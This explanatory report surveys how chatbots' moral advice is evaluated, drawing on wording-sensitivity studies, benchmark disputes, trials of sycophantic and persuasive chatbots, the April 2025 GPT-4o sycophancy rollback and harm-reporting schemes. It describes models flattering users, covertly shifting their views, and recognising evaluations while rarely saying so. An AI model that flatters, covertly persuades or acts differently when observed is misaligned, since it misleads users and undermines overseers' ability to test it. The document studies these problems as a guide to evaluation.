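Adding "not" to a statement can also change a model's verdict. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. Each model had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store", and separately with "He should not rob the store". The US commercial models agreed with the first statement 40% of the time and disagreed with the second 98% of the time. The study counts both responses as support for the robbery,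 so adding "not" raised measured support from 40% to 98%.

Most dilemmas produced smaller swings. Across all 14 dilemmas, support for the proposed act rose from 25% to 34% among US commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% among Chinese ones. Among four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, it rose from 24% to 77%.

These numbers overstate the problem, as Elkins and Chun acknowledge. Disagreeing that a man should not rob a store is not quite the same as supporting the robbery, and the models had to choose an answer before giving reasons. People who read a sample of the answers found that 39 of the 102 the measure had counted as support did not support the act, and 25 of those 39 opposed it. Even so, a woman who asks whether she should leave her partner may get different advice from one who asks whether she should stay, because of how the question is worded.

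Letting a model reason at length before it answers can make it less sensitive to wording. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was less than half as sensitive as the ordinary version. But four reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format of the instructions changed. A developer therefore has to test the actual product with the wordings people use, and test it again after changing the system prompt.

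### More favourable results

Other researchers think the tests make models look worse than they are. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, describes current systems as "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". The philosopher Seth Lazar, who co-wrote the 2025 study in which models struggled with untidy cases, has since worked on two studies with more optimistic results.

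Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that *MOREBENCH* made an unfair comparison. Its experts wrote rubrics, which are long lists of criteria, while the models wrote open answers, and no sensible answer covers everything on such a list. When Zhu and Lazar gave three leading models the experts' task on 100 of the dilemmas, the models' rubrics covered 83.6 to 89.0% of what the experts' rubrics contained. The same models' open answers had scored only 68.2 to 71.9.

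The models' rubrics also included points the experts had missed. Zhu and Lazar picked 100 dilemmas where the experts seemed to have the most points of their own, and compared the experts' rubrics with those of 11 models. Even on these dilemmas, points found only in a model's rubric outnumbered points found only in an expert's by 2.26 to 1. Many of the models' extra points concerned uncertainty, practical steps, or the difference between a fact and an assumption, all of which Dana's chatbot missed.

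They then had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 of the experts' criteria. *MOREBENCH* had told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but 44% seemed too specific. GPT-5.4 rewrote these with a second model reviewing its changes, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is good evidence that models can identify which considerations matter in a written dilemma, but weaker evidence of how well they apply them. The models met criteria that AI models had loosened, and the new scores barely separate strong models from weak ones. GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, and Gemma 3 4B, a far smaller model, scored 89.0. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a rubric is a different task from giving a sound answer. A chatbot might write "asks for the other person's side" in a rubric and still not ask Dana about the keys.

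Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested the effect of clutter again with newer models and far more cases. They generated 1,000 moral cases and added clutter in the form of a short unrelated story before the case, irrelevant details inside it, or an earlier conversation about something else. Eight models from 2026 listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the clutter.

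The researchers compared the lists by converting each one into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how similar the two strings were, with 1 as the maximum. Lists for the same case with and without clutter averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. Lists for unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69. A much weaker model, which they included as a check, scored about as low as unrelated cases under some kinds of clutter, so the measure can detect a failure.

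The clutter often changed how many features a model listed. The researchers think the model was dividing the same content more or less finely, but they cannot rule out moral changes too subtle for their measure to detect. They also note that a model could score well by producing the same bland list every time.

A model can list the same features of a case twice and still reach different verdicts, because it can weigh those features differently. Zhu and Lazar mention a study by Shaw and colleagues in which unrelated emotional stories shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues used stories from the same study and found that the lists of features did not change much. Dana acts on the verdict, so a developer would need to test the verdict as well as the list.

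### How rare a harm can tests find?

The studies so far measure how well models do on average. They can miss rare harms for the same reason that a drug trial can miss rare liver failures. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

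p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 tests turn up no harmful answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. The result cannot exclude any lower rate. A chatbot that gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 uses would pass all 3,000 tests about 97% of the time.

The rule also gives the number of tests needed to find a harm of a given rarity. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses, a developer needs about 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 tests. Even a harm this rare matters in a popular chatbot, because at 100 million uses a day it would produce 1,000 harmful answers a day, or 365,000 a year.

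| Tests with no harmful answer | Highest rate still plausible | Harmful answers a day at that rate, with 100 million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

Developers can run 300,000 tests on software, which is a real advantage over drug trials, but checking the answers is harder than running the tests. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers, the developer needs 600,000 tests for the same chance of catching one. False alarms are a bigger problem. At the rate above, 300,000 tests would produce about three harmful answers. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless answers, it would also raise about 3,000 false alarms, and someone would have to read all the flagged answers to find the harmful ones.

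The tests also have to be independent, so asking the same question many times does not count as many tests. Elkins and Chun collected nearly 27,000 answers to only 14 dilemmas. That is enough answers to measure how consistently a model responds to those dilemmas, but 14 dilemmas are far too few to show how it would handle the variety of situations users bring.

### Why test prompts are not a sample of real use

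The rule of three also requires the test questions to be a random sample of what users ask. Moral tests hardly ever meet this requirement, so we can rarely infer anything about real use from a clean result.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100 long conversations with someone in crisis, and never otherwise. If such conversations make up 1 in every 1,000 uses, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000, or 1,000 cases a day at 100 million uses a day. A million short test questions would not reveal the problem, but 300 realistic long conversations with people in crisis would have a 95% chance of revealing it at least once.

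Testers therefore gain more by thinking of dangerous situations than by adding questions like the ones they already have. But this approach misses any situation that nobody thinks of. Developers also can't estimate the overall rate of harm from a set of deliberately hard cases unless they know how common each situation is in real use.

Existing test sets are far from random samples. The Moral Dilemma Dataset comes from a single English-language forum where people choose to describe their quarrels to strangers. Russo and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the posts, then dropped every post that the model could still trace to the forum, leaving 7.2% of the posts. This was reasonable because models may have memorised the forum's style, but the remaining posts do not represent even that forum. They also include few from people like Marc, who might have described the same evening quite differently.

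Most of these tests also consist of one message and one answer, whereas a user may come back to the same quarrel for weeks. Tests can miss a harmful tone that runs through thousands of answers if no question was written to detect it. In April 2025, for example, a GPT-4o update that flattered users passed OpenAI's tests. Even with good questions, testing the model alone doesn't show what people do with its advice, which researchers can study only with real people.

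Models also often recognise that they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. Anthropic audited a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 43% of the transcripts the model's awareness of being tested was linked to a choice it made. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

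## Controlled experiments with people who receive AI moral advice

Researchers can test how advice affects people by randomly assigning them to different chatbots and comparing the groups afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, temperament and everything else, so a later difference between them is probably due to the advice. Drug trials use the same method, but most experiments on AI advice are far shorter and mostly measure what people say they think or intend to do.

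### From trolley cases to everyday dilemmas

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an early experiment in which people read ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT did not always recommend the same answer, but its advice influenced people's judgments even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Participants also underestimated how much the advice had influenced them, and people who do not notice an influence are unlikely to report it as a harm.

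The reasons ChatGPT gave may have mattered little. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) used the version of the trolley problem in which someone must push a stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley. The researchers removed the argument from some of ChatGPT's answers, and the recommendation alone still swayed people. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reported two studies with 1,925 people in total and found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. Decisions based on negative emotions were harder to shift.

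In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday choices between one's own interest and someone else's, rather than trolley problems, which few people ever face. People considered human advisers more trustworthy than AI, but the same advice changed their answers just as much when they thought an AI had written it. In a second experiment, a chatbot that had earlier given poor, rambling advice was as persuasive as one that had given good advice. In a third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

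People therefore seem to check that advice sounds sensible and go no further. The advice Dana received would have passed that check.

Experts can miss an AI system's influence too. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, the specialists chose between two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent favoured. They chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Asked later to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. These were technical choices, but like many moral ones they had no agreed right answer.

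### Advice that takes the user's side

Myra Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should not. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, covers three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as leaving somebody out, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to treat that person's actions as either justified or unacceptable.

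Afterwards, people rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. Those with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The 95% confidence interval for the second difference was 0.22 to 0.75 points, so the effect is probably real but could be quite small.

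In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. The drop in willingness to repair was larger, at 1.34 and 1.04 points, which suggests that experiments with imaginary cases overstate the effect in real ones. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the story. Half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one. Telling people that a human had written the reply did not change its effect on their judgment.

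The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore could not show how much of the gap came from flattery making people less willing to apologise and how much came from criticism making them more willing. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, so some participants may have owed nobody an apology. Participants answered the questions straight after the conversation, so the experiment could not show whether anyone later made up.

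### Whether people follow the advice, and whether it helps

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute recruited 2,302 people representative of the UK population. Each person had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, using versions of the chatbot that differed in how cautious, practical and personalised they were. The ninth group, a control, talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned for a follow-up two to three weeks later.

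By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, a difference of about 16 percentage points. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the problem group's rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. When an AI grader rated advice as high-stakes, people followed it more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found no sign that higher stakes made people more cautious.

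Following the advice did not make people better off than talking about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score and measured how it changed from before the conversation. Just after the conversation, the change was 0.09 lower for people who had discussed a problem than for the hobby group. At the follow-up, the gap was 0.02, with an interval that included zero. People who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who ignored it, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. Those who followed either kind of advice may simply have been more ready to make changes.

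Every group talked to a chatbot, so we cannot tell from the trial how AI advice compares with a friend's advice or with no advice. The researchers also relied on participants' own reports of what they had done. A safety filter replaced any reply that looked harmful, which the chatbots people ordinarily use may not do.

### Gradual and lasting changes

People may consult a chatbot for years, so small changes in their moral views could add up. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Each person also had neutral conversations about other acts. The researchers asked for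 new ratings straight afterwards and again about two weeks later.

When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, then to 7.0. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more or less likeable than the neutral one, which the researchers take as a sign that participants did not notice the persuasion.

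Regression to the mean might explain part of this. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low ratings tend to move that way on a second try even if nobody argues about them. The average for the neutral conversations would not reveal this because it mixed high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but the study still needs repeating because it had so few participants.

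In a much larger experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

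The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI persuades people in studies but that there is no evidence it does so in the wider world.

This finding is reassuring about casual influence on political opinions, but less so about moral advice. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her partner has started the conversation herself. The economic policy may also have come up only occasionally, whereas a user in the middle of a quarrel may return to the subject every evening. Finally, the covert chatbot argued against what people already believed, while a flattering chatbot pushes them further in the direction they already lean, which may be easier.

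### Why approval is a poor measure

Drug trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a quick measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, researchers may measure blood pressure instead of waiting years for strokes to occur. A surrogate can mislead if a drug improves it without improving the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths. A trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than those on a placebo.

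The obvious proxy for the quality of moral advice is whether people like it, and chatbots do very well by that measure. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They considered the AI's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and found no clear difference in nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

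*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) had a similar result. In that study, 299 US adults rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those written by undergraduates, without knowing the source of either. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to the AI's writing style. A researcher on the Wharton business school study *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* told Knowledge at Wharton that AI models had become "really capable of finding our sweet spots".

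None of the raters had to live with the advice. When researchers measured both approval and an effect on the person, people sometimes preferred the replies that had worse effects on them. In the sycophancy experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. People found the chatbot more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory. Ordinary users also rate potentially disempowering conversations above average.

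Feeling better after a conversation is also a doubtful surrogate outcome. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested a chatbot adjusted to seek or avoid a personal bond with its users. Over a month, the bond-seeking version improved people's mood just after each conversation by 2.5 percentage points more than the other version did, but it had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

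### What the experiments miss

These studies seldom include the people most likely to come to serious harm. Cheng and colleagues chose mild conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, and Luettgau and colleagues did not recruit people in crisis. Even if they had, the samples would be too small to detect rare harms. None of the 2,302 people in the UK trial reported seeing harmful or distressing content, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 770.

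The experiments are also short. The longest lasted eight weeks, but consulting a chatbot about every quarrel might take years to change a marriage or a friendship.

All of these experiments measured only the person who received the advice, not the person it was about. If Dana had taken part in the sycophancy experiment, it would have recorded how right she felt and whether she meant to make up with Marc, but not what happened to him. Even among participants, a stated intention may not lead to action. Researchers can sometimes measure behaviour directly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to a charity. But a donation is a single act that a researcher can observe immediately, unlike leaving home or cutting off a parent.

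### A better trial

To test whether a chatbot does less harm if it asks for missing facts before judging a quarrel, researchers could enrol couples in advance, with both partners' consent, and randomly assign each couple to the usual chatbot, one that asks first, or no chatbot. Another group could see advice only on request, since how people get the advice may matter. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) used such a design with 3,793 adults, who saw no AI advice, could click for it, saw it by default, or saw advice that encouraged them to reflect.

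The main outcome should be what happened to each partner over the next six months. Blinded reviewers could rate any harm to each partner on the 0-to-4 severity scale. The researchers would also ask what each partner had done and whether the user still agreed with the advice on reflection. They could record approval too, mainly to see whether it predicts the other outcomes.

Enrolling both partners would leave out many abusive relationships, where an interview might be dangerous. The researchers would need a rule for stopping early and staff to read worrying conversations. At the end, they should also tell participants what was wrong with any bad advice. This may undo some of the damage, because Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of a chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories.

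The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. With n people in each group and a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, that difference must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. If d is the difference divided by σ, then

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

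The confidence interval for willingness to repair in the live chats implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the drop of 0.49 points gives d ≈ 0.26 and n ≈ 230. If only half the effect remained after six months, the trial would need about 930 people per group, or 1,160 if a fifth of them dropped out. For a harm that either happens or does not, with rates p₁ and p₂ in the two groups, the formula becomes

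n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Difference the trial should detect | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 0.36 standard deviations, as after one openly persuasive conversation | 120 |
| 0.26 standard deviations, as in willingness to repair a conflict | 230 |
| 0.13 standard deviations, half of that effect | 930 |
| 0.034 standard deviations, as after eight weeks of covert persuasion | 13,600 |
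| A serious harm that rises from 2% to 3% of people | 3,800 |
| A serious harm that rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 people | 235,000 |

Adjusting for the answers people gave before the trial would reduce the first four numbers. Even so, with about 1,050 people per group, Velez and colleagues could establish that covert persuasion had a small effect but could not measure it precisely.

A trial this long may also outlast the product. Luettgau and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 and published their results in November 2025. Trials are therefore better suited to studying behaviours that recur across model versions, such as flattery or judging after hearing only one side of a story, than to approving a particular version. A developer could reach 235,000 people per group by randomly assigning ordinary users to two versions of its chatbot, but it would still have to find out what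 happened afterwards to those users and to the people they had asked about.

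## Individual reports of harm

Once a chatbot is in use, its developer may first learn that it has harmed someone from a report by that person or somebody close to them. Such a report can describe a harm that no tester thought of, and similar reports may reveal a pattern.

### What a usable report contains

Drug regulators accept a report as valid if it has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and an adverse event. The report does not need to name the patient. An age, a sex or a set of initials is enough to show that the report is about a real person, and it helps reviewers notice when two people have reported the same case. A nurse's report that a woman of 62 developed a rash two days after starting a certain antibiotic would be valid, but a claim that the antibiotic gives people rashes would not, because nobody could follow it up or count it.

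Better reports also include the details that Balendran and colleagues list: the dose, the treatment dates, the batch number, the reason for the prescription, any other drugs the patient was taking, how doctors treated the reaction, and how it ended. Each item helps a reviewer rule an explanation in or out. For example, a cluster of reports with the same batch number points to a manufacturing fault rather than a problem with the drug itself.

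For an AI system, they would add the version, the hardware and software, the data preparation steps, the sequence of events before the error, and any other systems that influenced the output. Developers already keep automatic logs, but these often leave out the circumstances. A log of Dana's conversation would contain every word she typed, but not why Marc took the keys or where she slept that week.

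Some of these items matter less for moral advice than for medical images. The hardware hardly matters, but the settings do, and so does any memory feature that carries notes between conversations. A report of moral advice also has to describe both the judgment and what happened afterwards, and it may concern two or more people who were affected in different ways.

Balendran and colleagues suggest that people could report non-sensitive faults on public sites such as GitHub, where programmers track bugs, and sensitive ones to a private database. Nearly every report about moral advice would have to go to the private database, because it would describe somebody's marriage, family or job.

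### A report form

A form for reporting harmful moral judgments could have three parts, so that nobody has to answer questions they know nothing about. The reporter would describe what happened, the developer would add the technical details, and a reviewer would assess the case. Here is the form filled in for Dana.

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| *For the reporter* | |
| Who are you, and what is your connection to the conversation? | Dana, 34. I was the user. |
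| Who else did it affect? | Marc, 36, my boyfriend at the time. He doesn't know about the conversation or this report. |
| Which product was it, and when? | A chatbot app on my phone, Saturday 14 March 2026, about 11.40 pm. |
| What did you tell it? | Marc had shouted at me for staying out late and taken my car keys. |
| What did it advise or decide? | It said this was abuse and I should leave him. |
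| What did it not know? | I'd had three glasses of wine and wanted to drive to my sister's. |
| What happened next? | I moved out on the Wednesday and now rent a flat. Marc is struggling with the rent on the old one. |
| What else influenced you? | We had argued a lot that winter, and a friend had already told me to leave. |
| What do you think of the advice now? | I may have been right to go, but it should have asked about the keys. |
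| *For the developer* | |
| Model version | Update of 9 March, standard system prompt, memory on. |
| Other systems involved | The memory feature supplied a note from January that Marc "gets angry". |
| Result of rerunning the conversation | The chatbot called Marc abusive in 17 of 20 reruns, and in 9 of 20 without the note. |
| *For the reviewer* | |
| Faults in the process | It judged someone who was absent, did not ask for missing facts, and recommended a step that is hard to undo. |
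| Breach of law or policy | None. |
| Severity, from 0 to 4 | Dana 2, Marc 2 (provisional). |
| Did the advice cause the harm? | Possible. |

Dana only has to describe what happened. She does not have to say that the chatbot made a moral error, or even that she regrets leaving. The question about other influences serves the same purpose as the list of other drugs in a medical report. Her friend's advice is one reason the reviewer can only call the chatbot a "possible" cause.

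The reruns are a small version of the ablation studies that Balendran and colleagues recommend. They suggest that an old note made the harsh verdict more likely, which neither Dana nor a reader of the conversation could have known.

The form also has the conversation's weakness, because the reviewer hears only from Dana. A reviewer who rated the harm to Marc on her word alone would repeat the chatbot's mistake, so that rating stays provisional. But contacting Marc could endanger Dana if he really was abusive, so the reviewer should ask her first and accept a refusal.

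### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People had no form like this in the best-documented case of public complaints about a chatbot's advice. OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, between May 2024 and April 2025, and the last one made the model flatter people.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how such an update works. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. Then they have it answer many prompts and score the answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

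The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. They were meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback, and one added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement.

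Before release, the model's results on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. OpenAI's safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Only the staff who spent time talking to the model had doubts. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

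The company therefore had to decide whether to trust the good test results or the few experienced testers who felt uneasy about the update. It released the update because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints spread quickly on social media. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes users posting examples of ChatGPT encouraging people to stop taking their medication and agreeing with conspiracy theories. Some complained that it had become worse at quantitative tasks, while others gave it absurd prompts to see what it would praise. *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (VentureBeat, 2025) reported that AI experts and former executives were also worried.

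OpenAI writes that it spent the weekend monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and that the problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Dai and colleagues consider the public complaints essential to this decision. OpenAI's account is less specific about them, although in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), the company thanks everyone who spoke up. There it blames the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

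Anyone investigating a report from that week would need to know almost to the hour when the conversation took place.

| Time | What a ChatGPT user would have had |
| --- | --- |
| Before 24 April | The previous version |
| 24 to 25 April | The previous version or the update, as the release progressed |
| 25 April to late on 27 April | The update |
| Late on 27 April to 28 April | The update with a changed system prompt |
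| 28 to 29 April | Either version, as the rollback progressed |

Users could not have worked out which model version they were using. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it properly, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information. A developer can solve this problem by automatically attaching the model version to each report.

OpenAI also changed its release process. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let interested users try some updates early, and announce even small changes. Most importantly, it said it would hold back a model over problems with its behaviour or personality even when the A/B tests looked good. One of its main lessons was that many people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier.

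### Why this fault was easy to catch

The fault appeared suddenly in a product with hundreds of millions of users, so people could compare their experiences within hours. Anyone could demonstrate it with a screenshot, and many of the screenshots were funny. Hardly anyone defended the behavior. OpenAI could also go back to an earlier version.

A fault in moral advice could easily lack all of these features. Suppose an update made a chatbot call an absent partner abusive in 12 of every 100 quarrels instead of 10. Each user would see one plausible answer and have no way to tell that the previous version would have said something else. Nobody would post the answer as a joke. If somebody noticed the change, people would argue about whether it was an improvement.

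Dai and colleagues compare the update with reports from about the same time, in which Reddit users described partners and relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during long exchanges with ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them, and they led to no comparably quick public action. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter gave a rough count of how many people had the same complaint, whereas Reddit threads and magazine articles emphasised individual stories. They also note that the delusions were probably harder to fix. That seems the more important reason, since restoring the previous version would not have stopped delusions that began before the update.

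### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose a permanent reporting system, called aggregated individual reporting, that would not depend on a complaint going viral. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. The reports must all concern the same AI system, or the administrator will learn little about how it behaves.

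People other than users may also be able to report harm. For ChatGPT, Dai and colleagues suggest that users' friends and relatives could report. In one of their sample reports, someone says that a chatbot has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. For a bank's loan software, every applicant could report.

The administrator of a reporting scheme may be the developer, an organisation that uses the AI system, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A developer knows when it changed the model and can fix faults itself, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them private. An outsider can put pressure on the developer through the press or the courts, but it knows little beyond what people report and cannot change the system. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, has more control than an outsider but less than the developer, because it can change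 how its staff use the system and complain to the developer.

Most importantly, the administrator must say which pattern will trigger action. Dai and colleagues give four examples. The first already operates on a large scale, the second and fourth are hypothetical, and the third comes from a study in a hospital system.

| System | Who reports | Administrator | Pattern that triggers action | Action |
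| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccines in the United States | Patients who had the vaccine | Federal health agencies | An event appears more often than expected, such as heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination | Further research and a warning |
| A bank's loan software | Applicants | A non-profit organisation | One group reports harm at a disproportionate rate | Evidence for a discrimination case |
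| An AI tool that writes medical notes | Clinicians | The hospital system | The tool repeatedly makes one type of error, such as getting medication schedules wrong | Feedback to the company and advice to clinicians |
| ChatGPT | Users | OpenAI | Dangerous behaviour, such as sycophancy, is widespread | A return to the previous version and a review of the tests |

A system that resolves each complaint separately can miss patterns across complaints. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, publishes complaints about banks and forwards each one to the bank, which must respond. Researchers have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them. By contrast, US health agencies continually search vaccine reports for patterns. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in individual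 patients, and later analysis of the reports helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men.

Combined reports can also persuade people who would dismiss a single story. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people in non-English-speaking countries had the worst experience. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything as a result.

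For advice about relationships, the trigger for a review should probably be a fault in how the chatbot reached its verdict. An administrator could decide in advance to read a sample of conversations whenever an update is followed by a doubling in reports that a chatbot judged an absent person without asking for facts. A trigger based on the verdict itself would be easy to manipulate. Dai and colleagues worry about people who file reports in bulk to damage a product, and people have more reason to do this over moral questions. Opponents of divorce could report every chatbot that told someone to leave a partner, and campaigners against domestic violence could do the same when the advice was to stay.

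The proposal has other weaknesses. Many people will not report harm, because they don't know they can or because it takes too long. Outside administrators often depend on grants and disappear when the money runs out. Dai and colleagues know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI, so they cannot yet say how people would behave if one existed. A developer could run the system and send a copy of each report to an outside body, which would combine the developer's knowledge with some independence.

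### Incident databases

Several public databases already collect reports of harm from AI. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that scans news headlines worldwide. The MIT AI Risk Repository takes cases from the AI Incident Database and adds labels, such as the type of risk.

These databases mostly contain news events and cover AI systems of every kind. When Dai and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, its latest entry, Incident 1075, was about New Orleans police who had used banned facial-recognition software, not about a particular mistake the software made. In 2024, Balendran and colleagues cited a much larger count of 10,196 AI-related incidents and hazards since 2014, but the FDA used to receive more reports than that in a single day.

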